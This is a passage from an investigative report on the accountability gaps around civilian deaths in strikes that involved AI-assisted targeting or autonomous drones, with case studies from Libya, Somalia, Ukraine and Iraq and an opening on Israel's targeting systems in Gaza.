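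Wes Bryant led harm assessments at the centre until the department forced him out after he objected to the cuts, so he has both inside knowledge and a grievance. He called the evaluation a "whitewash" and told The Intercept (*Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*, 2026) that the department had removed 90 per cent of posts and left the centre a "shell" with no view of investigations or operations. His complaint about scale is fair, because phrases in the evaluation such as "lost or reassigned" give little idea of how few people remained. He also charged that the inspector general ignored the attempt to close the centre, which is unfair because the evaluation describes the proposals to abolish it and the request to repeal its statute.

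Two episodes from 2026 suggest how the losses have affected the Pentagon's handling of outside reports. After the US attack on Venezuela in January, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which covers Latin America, but the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon referred the group to the depleted centre. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told senators that CENTCOM could not corroborate reports of strikes on Iranian schools and hospitals. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing such reports, and that only the one from Minab matched a US strike. The team may have had time in a weekend to compare a few dozen reports with a strike log, but it would have had little time to look for witnesses.

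The Intercept suggested that the abandoned database could have helped with such checks. Keeping reports in one place would have helped, but the database was for storing civilian-harm records, so staff would still have had to match each report to a strike. Senators have also asked whether the cuts contributed to the Minab school strike, but nobody has established that they did.

### Where the programme stands

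The cuts went against the advice of most of the military's senior commanders. Early in 2025 Hegseth gave them three options: cut staff by 65 per cent, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme, which was not one of the options. The nine votes therefore show only which cut those commanders thought least bad. CENTCOM warned that losing its team would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

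In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a new proposal for 70 full-time staff. It would let every regional command rebuild its team and would move the centre from the Army, which wanted to get rid of it, to the Joint Staff. Colby wrote that 70 staff would be enough to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to those harmed. The commanders supported the proposal. It would restore staffing to about 35 per cent of the original total, roughly the level left by the 65 per cent cut that Hegseth had offered the commanders a year earlier.

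Fadel and Bowman (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, that Hegseth had still not approved the proposal on 31 August. No later report of a decision seems to have appeared by early December. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a NATO meeting on protecting civilians in September, although it had helped found the group that met.

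The department also told the inspector general that it would finish reviewing its civilian-harm policy by 31 December 2026, to reflect the current leadership's priorities. That review could matter as much to victims as the staffing. The inspector general's summary of the legal requirements does not include a standard of proof, so the department may be free to replace "more likely than not" with a stricter one.

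### An AI assistant for civilian-harm work

While it was losing staff, the centre was developing an AI assistant by adding its collected guidance and expertise on civilian harm to AskSage, the Army's general-purpose AI platform. The assistant was meant to help military staff quickly analyse information about the civilian environment during operations. The centre also worked with a company, which its report does not name, to pilot a version inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled targeting platform. Separately, it built a layer for Maven's maps that shows the civilian environment to the people planning strikes.

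The 97 per cent time saving reported in July 2026 comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise run by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Civil affairs staff used the pilot to validate information about the civilian environment, and a check that used to take ten hours would take 18 minutes. The figure covers only that task, not judging whether a strike had killed anyone. The exercise may also have been an easy test, because the centre had complained that military exercises in general lacked a realistic civilian environment. Even so, three other Army corps asked for access to improve their targeting and operational decisions.

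So far, the assistant is a tool for use before a strike, and nobody has reported that the military has used it to assess real civilian deaths. That could change. The centre commissioned the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body, to study how to assess harm in a large war. The institute recommended using AI to analyse the data, and found that such wars may require estimates of harm across a whole campaign instead of incident by incident. Such an estimate might be good enough for a general, but a family could not learn from it whether an American bomb killed their daughter, and they would have no finding on which to base a claim.

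Software could help with parts of the work, such as searching a strike log for every attack near a reported place and time, trying different spellings of a village's name, and translating posts from Somali or Arabic. It might rescue claims that an overworked reviewer would drop, which is a serious argument for using it with one person left at CENTCOM.

To do the job well, the programme would need records that the military often keeps badly or does not share. It would need the time, place and weapon of every strike, video from before and after, outside reports with names and locations, any interviews, and past assessments, including those that commands later reversed. To judge the AI contribution, it would need to know which software flagged the target, what evidence the software displayed, which version was running, and what the operator accepted or changed. The shared database would have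 supplied the reports and assessments. After the Army stopped funding it, the centre began looking for a temporary replacement among existing systems.

If the assistant judges a strike that Maven helped to plan, both may rely on the same mistaken map. Suppose that the map wrongly shows an occupied building as empty in one case out of five. If a second, independent check has the same error rate, both will miss the family in

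0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4 per cent of cases. If the second check simply consults the same map, it repeats every mistake, and the rate stays at 20 per cent. Real reviews would fall somewhere in between, depending on how much new evidence, such as testimony or photographs from the ground, goes into them. In places like Jamaame, little of that evidence reaches the military unless somebody goes looking for it.

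Errors could also accumulate. A program trained on old assessments would learn from reports that commands had wrongly rejected, such as the first ones from the school near Raqqa, unless the records included the correction. If the military measured its targeting software by the number of civilian deaths it acknowledged, every wrongly rejected report would make the software look more accurate and give planners a reason to trust it more.

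The rule that people may not assess strikes they took part in should also apply to software. Someone outside a strike's chain of command would have to test the assistant against cases whose facts later became known. The centre is the obvious candidate, but current and former officials told The Intercept that its remaining staff may not investigate major incidents. One current official said the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the 2025 strikes in Yemen.

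## Libya, 2020, and Somalia, 2024: what wreckage can prove

When a military has stopped paying people to review its strikes, victims depend more on wreckage as evidence. Fragments often identify the weapon, and sometimes the air forces that own it, but finding out who was operating it and whether software chose the target is much harder. Strikes in Libya in 2020 and Somalia in 2024 illustrate both problems.

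### Two sentences about the Kargu-2

In the first half of 2020, Turkish drones, air defences and military advisers helped Libya's UN-recognised government drive the rival commander Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. One of the weapons was the Turkish company STM's Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. It became famous in 2021 as possibly the first "killer robot" to attack people.

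The Libya story comes from two sentences in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel, which monitors an arms embargo for the Security Council, wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys, as had other loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator.

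Because of the word "or", ordinary piloted drones may have carried out all the attacks, and "remotely engaged" suggests a person at the controls. Even a weapon that can attack without a link to an operator may have had one. The experts gave no date, place or number for attacks by the Kargu-2, and they did not report that it killed anyone. The targets they described were fighters and their supplies, not civilians.

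For this part of the report, the Panel cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, social media commentary and its own analysis. It did not list recovered software or intercepted radio signals, though the confidential sources may have had either. Covid restrictions limited the experts' travel, and they visited Libya in late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli had ended. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published on the French military affairs site Theatrum Belli, argues that nobody without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic could be sure they were fully autonomous.

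The Panel had little reason to settle the question, because a Kargu-2 breached the embargo simply by being in Libya. The experts recorded it as an illegal Turkish transfer, identified on 27 May 2020. They investigated the Bana, a cargo ship that carried Turkish artillery to Tripoli, much more thoroughly, obtaining written testimony from three crew members, photographs from on board and a receipt for fuel delivered in the port.

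Journalists claimed more than the Panel had. CNET's headline, preserved in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, presented an autonomous attack as a UN finding, and the article dated it to March 2020. The government did announce its offensive that month, but Haftar's forces did not leave the Tripoli area until early June. WRVO's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, had a similar headline but acknowledged in the text that the Panel had not explicitly reported any deaths. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) began with a drone "that can select and engage targets on its own" attacking soldiers, which a reader could easily take to mean that the drone had selected those soldiers itself.

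Even a careful article in The Verge misread the Panel on casualties. It says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones, but the Panel used that phrase for Pantsir air defence systems. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the article for the Red Cross's online casebook.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American drone researcher who helped bring the passage to public attention, thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning had guided the attacks. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more doubtful. He noted that artillery and long-range missiles had also hit the same troops, which makes it hard to tell which weapon caused a casualty. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said that the weapon had an autonomous mode but nobody knew whether the operator had used it.

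The manufacturer, STM, denied after the outcry that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. It had earlier advertised machine-learning software on the drone for use against targets such as vehicles and people. The two statements are compatible if the software only recognises and follows a target that a person has approved. But neither is strong evidence, because STM had a commercial reason to advertise the software and a reputational reason to issue the denial.

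### Turkish bombs and an unknown crew

On the evening of 18 March 2024, two strikes on a farm in Somalia's Lower Shabelle region killed 23 civilians, 14 of them children, and injured another 17 people, according to Amnesty International. Nobody has reported that AI played a part.

Somali troops had been fighting al-Shabaab nearby that day. At about 7.30 pm a drone strike destroyed a mosque in the village of Bagdad, and many residents fled to the Jaffey farm, about three kilometres away. The first strike on the farm hit people sheltering there. About half an hour later, the second hit people who had come from neighbouring villages to rescue the survivors. Maalim Adan Hussein Hassan Adow, a farmer who was in another town that night, lost his wife, three children, two nephews and a sister.

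Amnesty investigated remotely, interviewing 12 people and reviewing medical reports, satellite images and videos. Its weapons investigator examined photographs of the scrap metal and identified MAM-L glide bombs, which TB-2 drones drop. Turkey makes both the bombs and the drones. The researchers also found TB-2s on the runway at Mogadishu's airport in images going back to September 2022.

The evidence thus pointed to a small fleet of drones at a known airport, but it could not show who was flying them. Amnesty collected three accounts:

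- A source in the Somali government said that members of Somalia's intelligence agency flew the TB-2s in combat.
- Turkey told a separate UN panel in 2022 that it had not handed the drones over and operated them itself.
- Ahmed Malim Fiqi, then Somalia's interior minister, reportedly said in 2022 that Turkish forces flew the drones and Somali commanders supplied the targets.

Turkey's statement was partly a defence, because handing over the drones would have breached the UN arms embargo on Somalia. It was also two years old by the time of the strikes, and the arrangement may have changed. If Fiqi's version is correct, both governments would be answerable to the families.

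News outlets still assigned responsibility for the strikes, but they differed. AFP's *Amnesty says Somali strikes with Turkish drones killed civilians* (2024) attributed them to Somalia's military. Somali Guardian's *Turkey killed 23 civilians in Somalia airstrike* blamed Turkey in its headline, but its text said that Amnesty had accused the Somali government.

The day after the strikes, Somalia's information ministry said an operation with "international partners" had killed more than 30 militants in two villages, including 15 in an air strike in Bagdad. The ministry may have been counting people killed at the mosque, where Amnesty could not establish who the target was or whether anyone died. Amnesty wrote to both governments on 5 April to ask whose forces had controlled the drone, but neither had replied when it published its findings in May. All the victims belonged to the marginalised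 Gorgaarte clan, and one of its elders said nobody had offered an explanation, sympathy or compensation.

### What investigators can recover

Investigators usually start with fragments. They photograph each piece from several angles beside a ruler and look for fins, guidance parts and markings. They use the type of weapon to identify its manufacturer, and they can use a serial or lot number to identify the customer if the manufacturer will check its sales. In Libya, the maker of a Krusik mortar bomb told the Panel that it had supplied the United Arab Emirates. A manufacturing date also helps, because it sets the earliest time the weapon could have arrived. But several forces may own the same type of weapon, as with the American-made bombs whose remains Amnesty identified at Saada.

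Craters and blast marks are a rougher guide. A crater's width and depth give a range for the explosive weight, which can help distinguish a mortar shell from a large bomb, the main dispute at Jamaame. The pattern of fragment marks can indicate the direction of attack. This evidence deteriorates quickly as rain fills the crater and families clear the rubble. Explosions killed 17 civilians, nine of them from one family, at Qasr Bin Ghashir, near Tripoli, on 3 June 2020. The Panel's images proved heavy bombardment, but their resolution was too low to identify the type or origin of the explosives. The Panel did not mention AI in connection with those deaths.

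Satellite images from before and after an attack can narrow down when a building fell and show which aircraft were parked at a base, but they can miss events that happen at night or between satellite passes. Ships smuggling arms into Libyan ports unloaded at night or paused during the roughly 90 minutes of daytime commercial satellite coverage. The Lower Shabelle strikes came after dark, so at best a commercial satellite could probably have photographed the damage the next day.

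Public flight-tracking websites collect the identity and position signals that aircraft broadcast. The Panel used such data to confirm 89 flights to Libya by Turkish military cargo aircraft between 21 May and 31 December 2020, while a Libyan non-profit counted 105. Crews can switch the signals off, and armed drones on combat missions seldom broadcast at all, so flight data are better evidence of who supplies a war than of who carried out a particular strike.

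Investigators locate a video by matching the buildings, roads and trees in it to satellite images, and they can estimate the time from shadows. The Panel used this method to place a Turkish anti-aircraft gun at the gates of Tripoli's port, and Amnesty used it to place the TB-2s in Mogadishu. But a video of a drone taking off would not identify its pilot, who may be in another building or country.

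### A computer in the wreckage

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reported in The New York Times (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*) that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software would pick the exact target, most likely a propane tank.

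The Molniya drones that Ukrainian investigators recovered had cameras but no antennas, which rules out a pilot using radio. The fatal drone was one of about six flying together, and none of them was transmitting. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. The computer's memory was unencrypted, so the investigators could view stored terrain images for navigation and code that listed the kinds of object the drone would attack.

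The code matters most because a drone without an antenna could still be piloted through a fibre-optic cable or fly to preset coordinates. A cable would probably leave a spool in the wreckage, and a drone flying only to coordinates would not need code to recognise propane tanks.

This is much stronger evidence than the Panel published about Libya, but it comes from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Officials showed reporters two other drones, so outsiders have to rely on Ukrainian investigators for the claim that the fatal drone carried the same equipment.

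Even if the account is right in every detail, AI's part in these deaths is not simple. People ordered the attack on the petrol station, a civilian site. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the software was supposed to choose a tank, but the drone never got there because it failed to steer around a building, and three people died as a result.

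Other recovered weapons contained similar computers but supported much weaker conclusions. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera in a long-range drone shot down that June. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych) reports on Shahed wreckage from the same month that contained both an AI processor and a radio modem for control by a pilot. The V2U, another Russian drone, can find targets itself, but a pilot can also control it through Ukrainian mobile networks (Euromaidan Press, *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*). Ukrainian intelligence said only that the Jetson in a new Russian cruise missile "may indicate" the use of AI (ArmyInform, *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile*,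 2026).

| Weapon | Computer on board | Known means of human control | Who or what chose the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shahed-136, June 2025 | Jetson Orin | Radio, up to 150 km | Unknown |
| V2U drone | Jetson Orin | Mobile network | Unknown |
| S-71M Monokhrom missile, 2026 | Jetson Orin | Not reported | Unknown |
| Molniya drone, July 2026 | Jetson Orin, with readable code | None found | People chose the station; software probably chose the object there |

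An onboard computer shows what a weapon could do, but not whether it chose the target. The same hardware can select a target, track one that a pilot has already selected, or go unused while the pilot flies the whole way. Many Russian and Ukrainian drones use machine vision only for the final approach, after a person has picked the target.

The difference between finding a computer and finding silence on the radio can be written as odds:

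odds after the find = odds before × P(find | software chose the target) / P(find | a radio pilot chose it)

Suppose that software chooses the target in one of every four flights by a certain model of drone, so the odds that it chose the target in a given strike are 1 to 3. Every drone of that model carries the computer that runs the software, so finding one in the wreckage leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose also that radio monitors detected nothing during the strike, and that they would miss a pilot's signal only one time in 20. Hearing nothing multiplies the odds by 20, to 20 to 3, a probability of about 87 per cent. This calculation ignores drones that are steered through a cable or sent to preset coordinates, which also need no radio signal from a pilot.

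The radio evidence exists only if someone was recording at the time. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a drone that attacked autonomously looks the same afterwards as one that a pilot flew, and warns that taking the weapon apart will not always show what it can do. If Russia's engineers had encrypted the Molniya's memory, investigators would have had only a computer, a camera and the absence of an antenna to go on. Sealed logs inside weapons could record who or what chose the target, but investigators would still need a way to read them.

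### Why targeting software leaves nothing at the site

Decision-support software stays in the command centre, so none of it reaches the strike site. Even if investigators recovered a bomb's memory intact, they would find at most coordinates, which would be the same whether a program or a person had picked the target.

The type of error reveals little about whether AI was involved either. At El Buur, people watching live video mistook a woman and her child for a man, so a serious error is not evidence that software was involved. An accurate strike on the intended building doesn't rule it out. When no AI role is known, as at the Jaffey farm, the wreckage has left open whether AI was used.

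### What a low-capacity state could do itself

The first steps cost little. A nurse, police officer or local journalist with a phone can photograph fragments beside a ruler, record the location and note who handled each piece. A few days of training would cover this, along with the more important rule of leaving unexploded weapons alone. That rule limits the evidence these people can collect, because unexploded weapons often preserve the most. Some of the Molniya drones came down nearly intact, but only bomb disposal specialists should touch a drone in that condition.

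Identifying weapons and working out where videos were filmed take months of practice, though a small team could serve a whole country. Outside groups can also do this work from photographs, as Amnesty did. The Libyan non-profit's count of 105 Turkish flights suggests that local researchers can do some of it without state laboratories.

Recovering data from a damaged chip requires engineers and a laboratory, and catching radio signals requires receivers in the right place before the attack. Ukraine can do both partly because Russian drones hit its cities so often that investigators can compare many wrecks. Somalia is unlikely to manage either in al-Shabaab's territory. A state in that position would do better to preserve the chip and find a foreign laboratory it trusts.

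In Lower Shabelle, however, the Somali government could have investigated without a laboratory. Its information ministry had announced the operation, some of the wounded were in hospitals in Mogadishu, and the drones had been using the city's airport. It could have asked its intelligence agency who was flying that night. Amnesty says the government has a history of ignoring violations against marginalised communities such as the Gorgaarte, and of not seeking reparations from foreign forces.

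## Iraq, 2024: a death in an operation that used AI

Early on 3 February 2024, an explosion killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town on the Syrian border. American aircraft had bombed militia sites there that night, in an operation against more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, an official at US Central Command (CENTCOM) said machine learning had helped to find the targets. The military eventually accepted that it had killed a civilian. Nobody has established whether software helped to select the site whose bombing led to his death.

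### Two accounts of the explosion

The operation was retaliation for a drone attack on 28 January that killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. According to Airwars, aircraft including B-1 bombers dropped more than 125 guided munitions on seven facilities in about 30 minutes.

The places they hit included the Sikak compound in al-Qaim, which has about 440 houses. The Popular Mobilisation Forces (PMF), mostly Iranian-backed militias that Iraq's parliament made part of the state's forces in 2016, had taken over around 50 houses at its edge and stored weapons in a few of them.

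Al-Rawi's brother Anmar, who works at the local hospital, told CNN a few days later that the bombing had started a fire and that rockets from the weapons store flew in all directions for four hours (Tawfeeq, *‘We hold the US responsible,’ says brother of Iraqi student killed*). He said Abdul-Rahman went out to check on his father, and neighbours saw a stray rocket hit a car next to him.

A different account appeared two years later in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, in which Anmar describes a strike on a car parked metres from his brother. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) attributes the explosion to an American missile.

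The earlier account is probably more reliable. Anmar gave it within days, and it fits the Pentagon's report of large secondary explosions. The family also had no obvious reason to make up a militia rocket, since they were already blaming the United States.

If a stored rocket killed al-Rawi, the planners had found a real weapons store, and any software that helped them had worked. Any mistake was in bombing the store beside hundreds of homes without allowing for what was inside. If an American missile hit the car, investigators would need to know whether someone had aimed at the car or missed another target.

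### One death or two

Airwars reported the case to CJTF-OIR, the US-led task force fighting the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. The task force was still reviewing it in May (CJTF-OIR, 2024). In December, it accepted "two civilian deaths" in its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024), but the entry covered both al-Qaim and al-Mayadeen, a Syrian town that US forces bombed the same night. The Independent attributes both deaths to the al-Qaim strike, while Airwars notes in its incident entry that the report's wording doesn't show where they occurred.

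The Department of War's annual report on 2024 then listed one man killed at al-Qaim and nobody at al-Mayadeen. The department usually explains such differences by saying that CJTF-OIR counts deaths caused by the whole coalition. That cannot explain this difference, because CJTF-OIR had attributed both deaths to a US strike. Comparing all three cases that CJTF-OIR accepted in December suggests another explanation.

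| Incident | CJTF-OIR, December 2024 | Annual report on 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Babylon province, 26 December 2023 | 1 killed, 2 injured | 2 killed, 1 injured |
| Al-Qaim and al-Mayadeen, 2 February 2024 | 2 killed | 1 killed, at al-Qaim |
| Near al-Hasakah, 22 February 2024 | 1 killed, 2 injured | 1 killed, 2 injured |
| All three | 4 killed, 4 injured | 4 killed, 3 injured |

The death tolls for Babylon and al-Qaim are reversed and the total is the same, so somebody may have mixed up two lines, but that would not explain the change in the number of injured. Alternatively, the task force may have first accepted a death in Syria and later dropped it. Either way, the United States has accepted one death at al-Qaim, and its condolence letter names al-Rawi. The Department of War did not revise the entry in its August 2026 report.

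Airwars counts one to three civilian deaths at al-Qaim. Its sources named two men, al-Rawi and Sattar al-Jughaifi. Most described both as civilians, but a Facebook post listed them among the dead members of a PMF brigade. Local officials told CNN that al-Rawi was the only civilian among 16 dead. The PMF also put the toll at 16, all assigned to its own sites, so either al-Rawi was a seventeenth death or the PMF counted him as one of its own.

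Five of the PMF's 16 dead were at a medical facility. Medics are protected under the law of war even when they serve with an armed force, but the Pentagon's annual report counts only civilians. The United States has not publicly accepted those deaths.

### From an image to an approved strike

Project Maven began in 2017 to search drone footage that the military had too few analysts to watch. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, has run Maven's image-recognition work since January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, puts the resulting detections on a map with other intelligence. In 2024 CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS that cites Katrina Manson's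 book *Project Maven*.

Engineers first train a model on images that people have labelled. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. The model then scans new satellite or drone images for objects such as rocket launchers. A map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones, such as schools and hospitals, in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting.

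An analyst accepts or rejects the detections. Planners check an accepted object against other intelligence, choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm before someone authorises the strike. The current system can also rank available aircraft and send the order.

CENTCOM was making less use of AI in February 2024. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven helped to find possible targets but did not verify them or launch weapons, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. In exercises in late 2023, software had "frequently" done worse than people at proposing an order of attack or the best weapon. A chatbot is very unlikely to have been used, because Palantir only announced its deal to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks nine months after the strikes.

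Each stage could leave a record relevant to al-Rawi's death, though CENTCOM has not said which of these it keeps.

| Stage | Possible record | What it could show about al-Qaim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Image, time, label, confidence score, model version | Whether software flagged the weapons store |
| Human check | Who accepted the detection, when, and any correction | How closely anyone examined it |
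| Target selection | Intelligence behind the target | Whether planners relied on the detection or already knew the site |
| Weapon and harm estimate | Munition, blast area, expected deaths | Whether planners allowed for stored rockets exploding |
| Strike and damage check | Aim point, approval, video | Whether an American weapon or a stored rocket hit the car |

The target selection record would be the most useful. The PMF had held those houses for several years, so American analysts may have known about them long before Maven detected them. In that case, a detection might have confirmed a target without influencing its selection. If the medical facility was mapped as a no-strike zone, investigators would want to know whether anyone approved a strike close to it. If it was missing from the map, they would want to know why.

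How well a human check works depends on how carefully the person does it. Moore said that a person checks every step that involves AI, and that mistakes tend to be "pretty obvious". But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

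### How accurate Maven was

In the best-known figures, from 2024, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in some conditions.

Airwars applies the lower figure to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where al-Qaim lies. But *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that deserts dominated Maven's training data and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. Manson's book likewise describes models whose success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle. Maven may therefore have done better around al-Qaim than the lower figure suggests, but no published test covers that area.

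These percentages also reveal little about the risk to civilians. A system that finds 60 per cent of rocket launchers misses the other 40 per cent, which mostly matters to the people those launchers threaten. What endangers civilians is the number of ordinary objects it mistakes for launchers. Manson reports that, long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still produced ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Suppose that analysts search 25 square kilometres at that rate and wrongly accept 2 per cent of the false detections. The number that get through is

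10 × 25 × 0.02 = 5

Later checks should catch some of those five. But the weapons store at al-Qaim seems to have been real, so a poor estimate of the effects of its explosion is a more likely cause of al-Rawi's death than a false detection.

Software might also help to protect civilians. In one test, an algorithm spotted a shepherd in less than a second, while an analyst had needed 40 seconds. Faster detection would not have helped al-Rawi if, as his brother first said, he went outside after the bombs had fallen.

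No newer percentages appear to be public. NGA says it has improved its models to "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no figures. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026) might contain newer figures, but it is classified, including its one recommendation, and the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) has no redacted version to release.

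### CENTCOM's two answers

Airwars and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the mistake. A spokesperson answered that there had been a thorough internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described, and added that investigators had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate.

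The second answer is odd if taken literally. CENTCOM had announced more than 85 targets for the whole operation, which was the one Moore was talking about, and the strike at al-Qaim almost certainly hit one of them. But CENTCOM may not know whether Maven contributed to this particular target, since Moore's remarks could have been true of the operation as a whole without being true of every site.

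The two answers can both be true only if the first means very little. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology behind the choice of target. Such an investigation would contain no indication of AI use even if the planners had used it.

NGA's labels show that this information can be recorded. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that the agency now puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on products that no human has touched, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The label includes a matrix of the steps that a machine performed, such as analysing the image or distributing the result. Software fills it in, so analysts spend no time on it.

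Whitworth described the label as new 16 months after al-Rawi's death, so it probably did not exist when planners chose the targets. It also may not cover the most common case, in which an analyst accepts a machine's detection and passes it on. NGA feeds Maven detections into several other platforms and has not said whether any label stays with them in a target file. The label is therefore weak evidence that CENTCOM could trace the 2024 detections. For strikes since mid-2025, it makes the claim of "no way of knowing" harder to accept, at least where planners used a labelled product.

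There are three possible explanations for CENTCOM's answer:

- **No record was kept.** Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the answer implies this. It is plausible, because CENTCOM had been using the algorithms in real operations for only about four months. The military does discard useful data: Maven's developers found that Navy submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. But the Pentagon's 2023 instruction already required it to archive accurate data on its operations as far as practicable.
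- **The record was not consulted.** The detections came from models that NGA ran, while a task force under CENTCOM assessed the death. The spokesperson may have looked only at the assessment file. By March 2026 CENTCOM also had very few civilian-harm staff left to search anywhere else.
- **The record was withheld.** Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and a command could have good reason to avoid linking a new system to a dead student. But it could have declined to discuss targeting methods, as militaries often do, without claiming ignorance.

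The second explanation seems the most likely, because it doesn't require missing data or a lie. The problem it describes would also be the easiest to fix. CENTCOM could ask NGA for any detections at the site before the strike, ask the analysts what they relied on, and ask Moore's former office how it knew that Maven had helped.

The Pentagon's rules may not lead anyone to do this. A command can reopen an assessment if new information could change the result, but evidence of AI use would not change the finding that a US strike killed al-Rawi. The rules do allow a commander to order a separate investigation into matters outside an assessment's scope, but nobody has reported that CENTCOM ordered one.

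All the US regional commands were using Maven by September 2026, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and it had helped to find targets in the war with Iran. AFRICOM's use of Maven does not show that Maven contributed to any strike in Somalia, but relatives there who asked could receive the same answer as the al-Rawi family.

### What the family and Iraq's government asked for

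The family received a two-sentence letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025, almost a year after the death. It did not describe the strike or explain who would be held accountable. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairing the family's home. Anmar told Airwars that the US military had paid nothing.

The Department of War's annual report on 2024 described a possible ex gratia payment as "under consideration". The report published in August 2026 does not mention the payment. Payments in Iraq were possible, because the task force had worked with a non-governmental organisation to offer them to the families from the Babylon strike. Those families wanted no further contact.

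Iraq's government had more influence than the authorities in Somalia or northern Yemen. It summoned the American chargé d'affaires to deliver a formal protest against the attack on its security forces and civilian sites. It also denied a White House claim that Washington had warned it in advance, and White House spokesman John Kirby apologised for the error. The American assessment then used information from Iraq's Foreign Ministry, among other sources, but involved no witness interviews or site visit.

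The protest came before Moore's interview, so Iraq had no public reason at that point to ask about AI. American troops were in the country at Iraq's invitation, which gave it some bargaining power, and it could later have asked whether the intelligence behind the al-Qaim target included a Maven detection. No such request has been reported.

An inquiry could also have established what hit the car. Civil defence workers searched the wreck that night, and Iraqi security forces later inspected a damaged car in the town. A marked fragment might have shown whether it was an American missile or a militia rocket. But the PMF belongs to the Iraqi state, and the law of war also requires defenders, where feasible, to keep military sites away from civilians. An honest inquiry would therefore have had to examine why government-recognised forces were storing rockets beside 440 homes.

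## Gaza since 2023: targeting systems known through insiders

CENTCOM could not or would not say whether Maven had flagged the site in Iraq where Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died. The public knows much more about the software Israel used to find targets in Gaza, because intelligence officers who worked with it talked to journalists.

Most of the detail comes from two +972 Magazine articles, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) and *‘Lavender’* (2024). The magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, worked on both with its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence spoke anonymously for the first article, and six officers who had been involved in using AI to generate targets during the war did so for the second.

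### What the officers described

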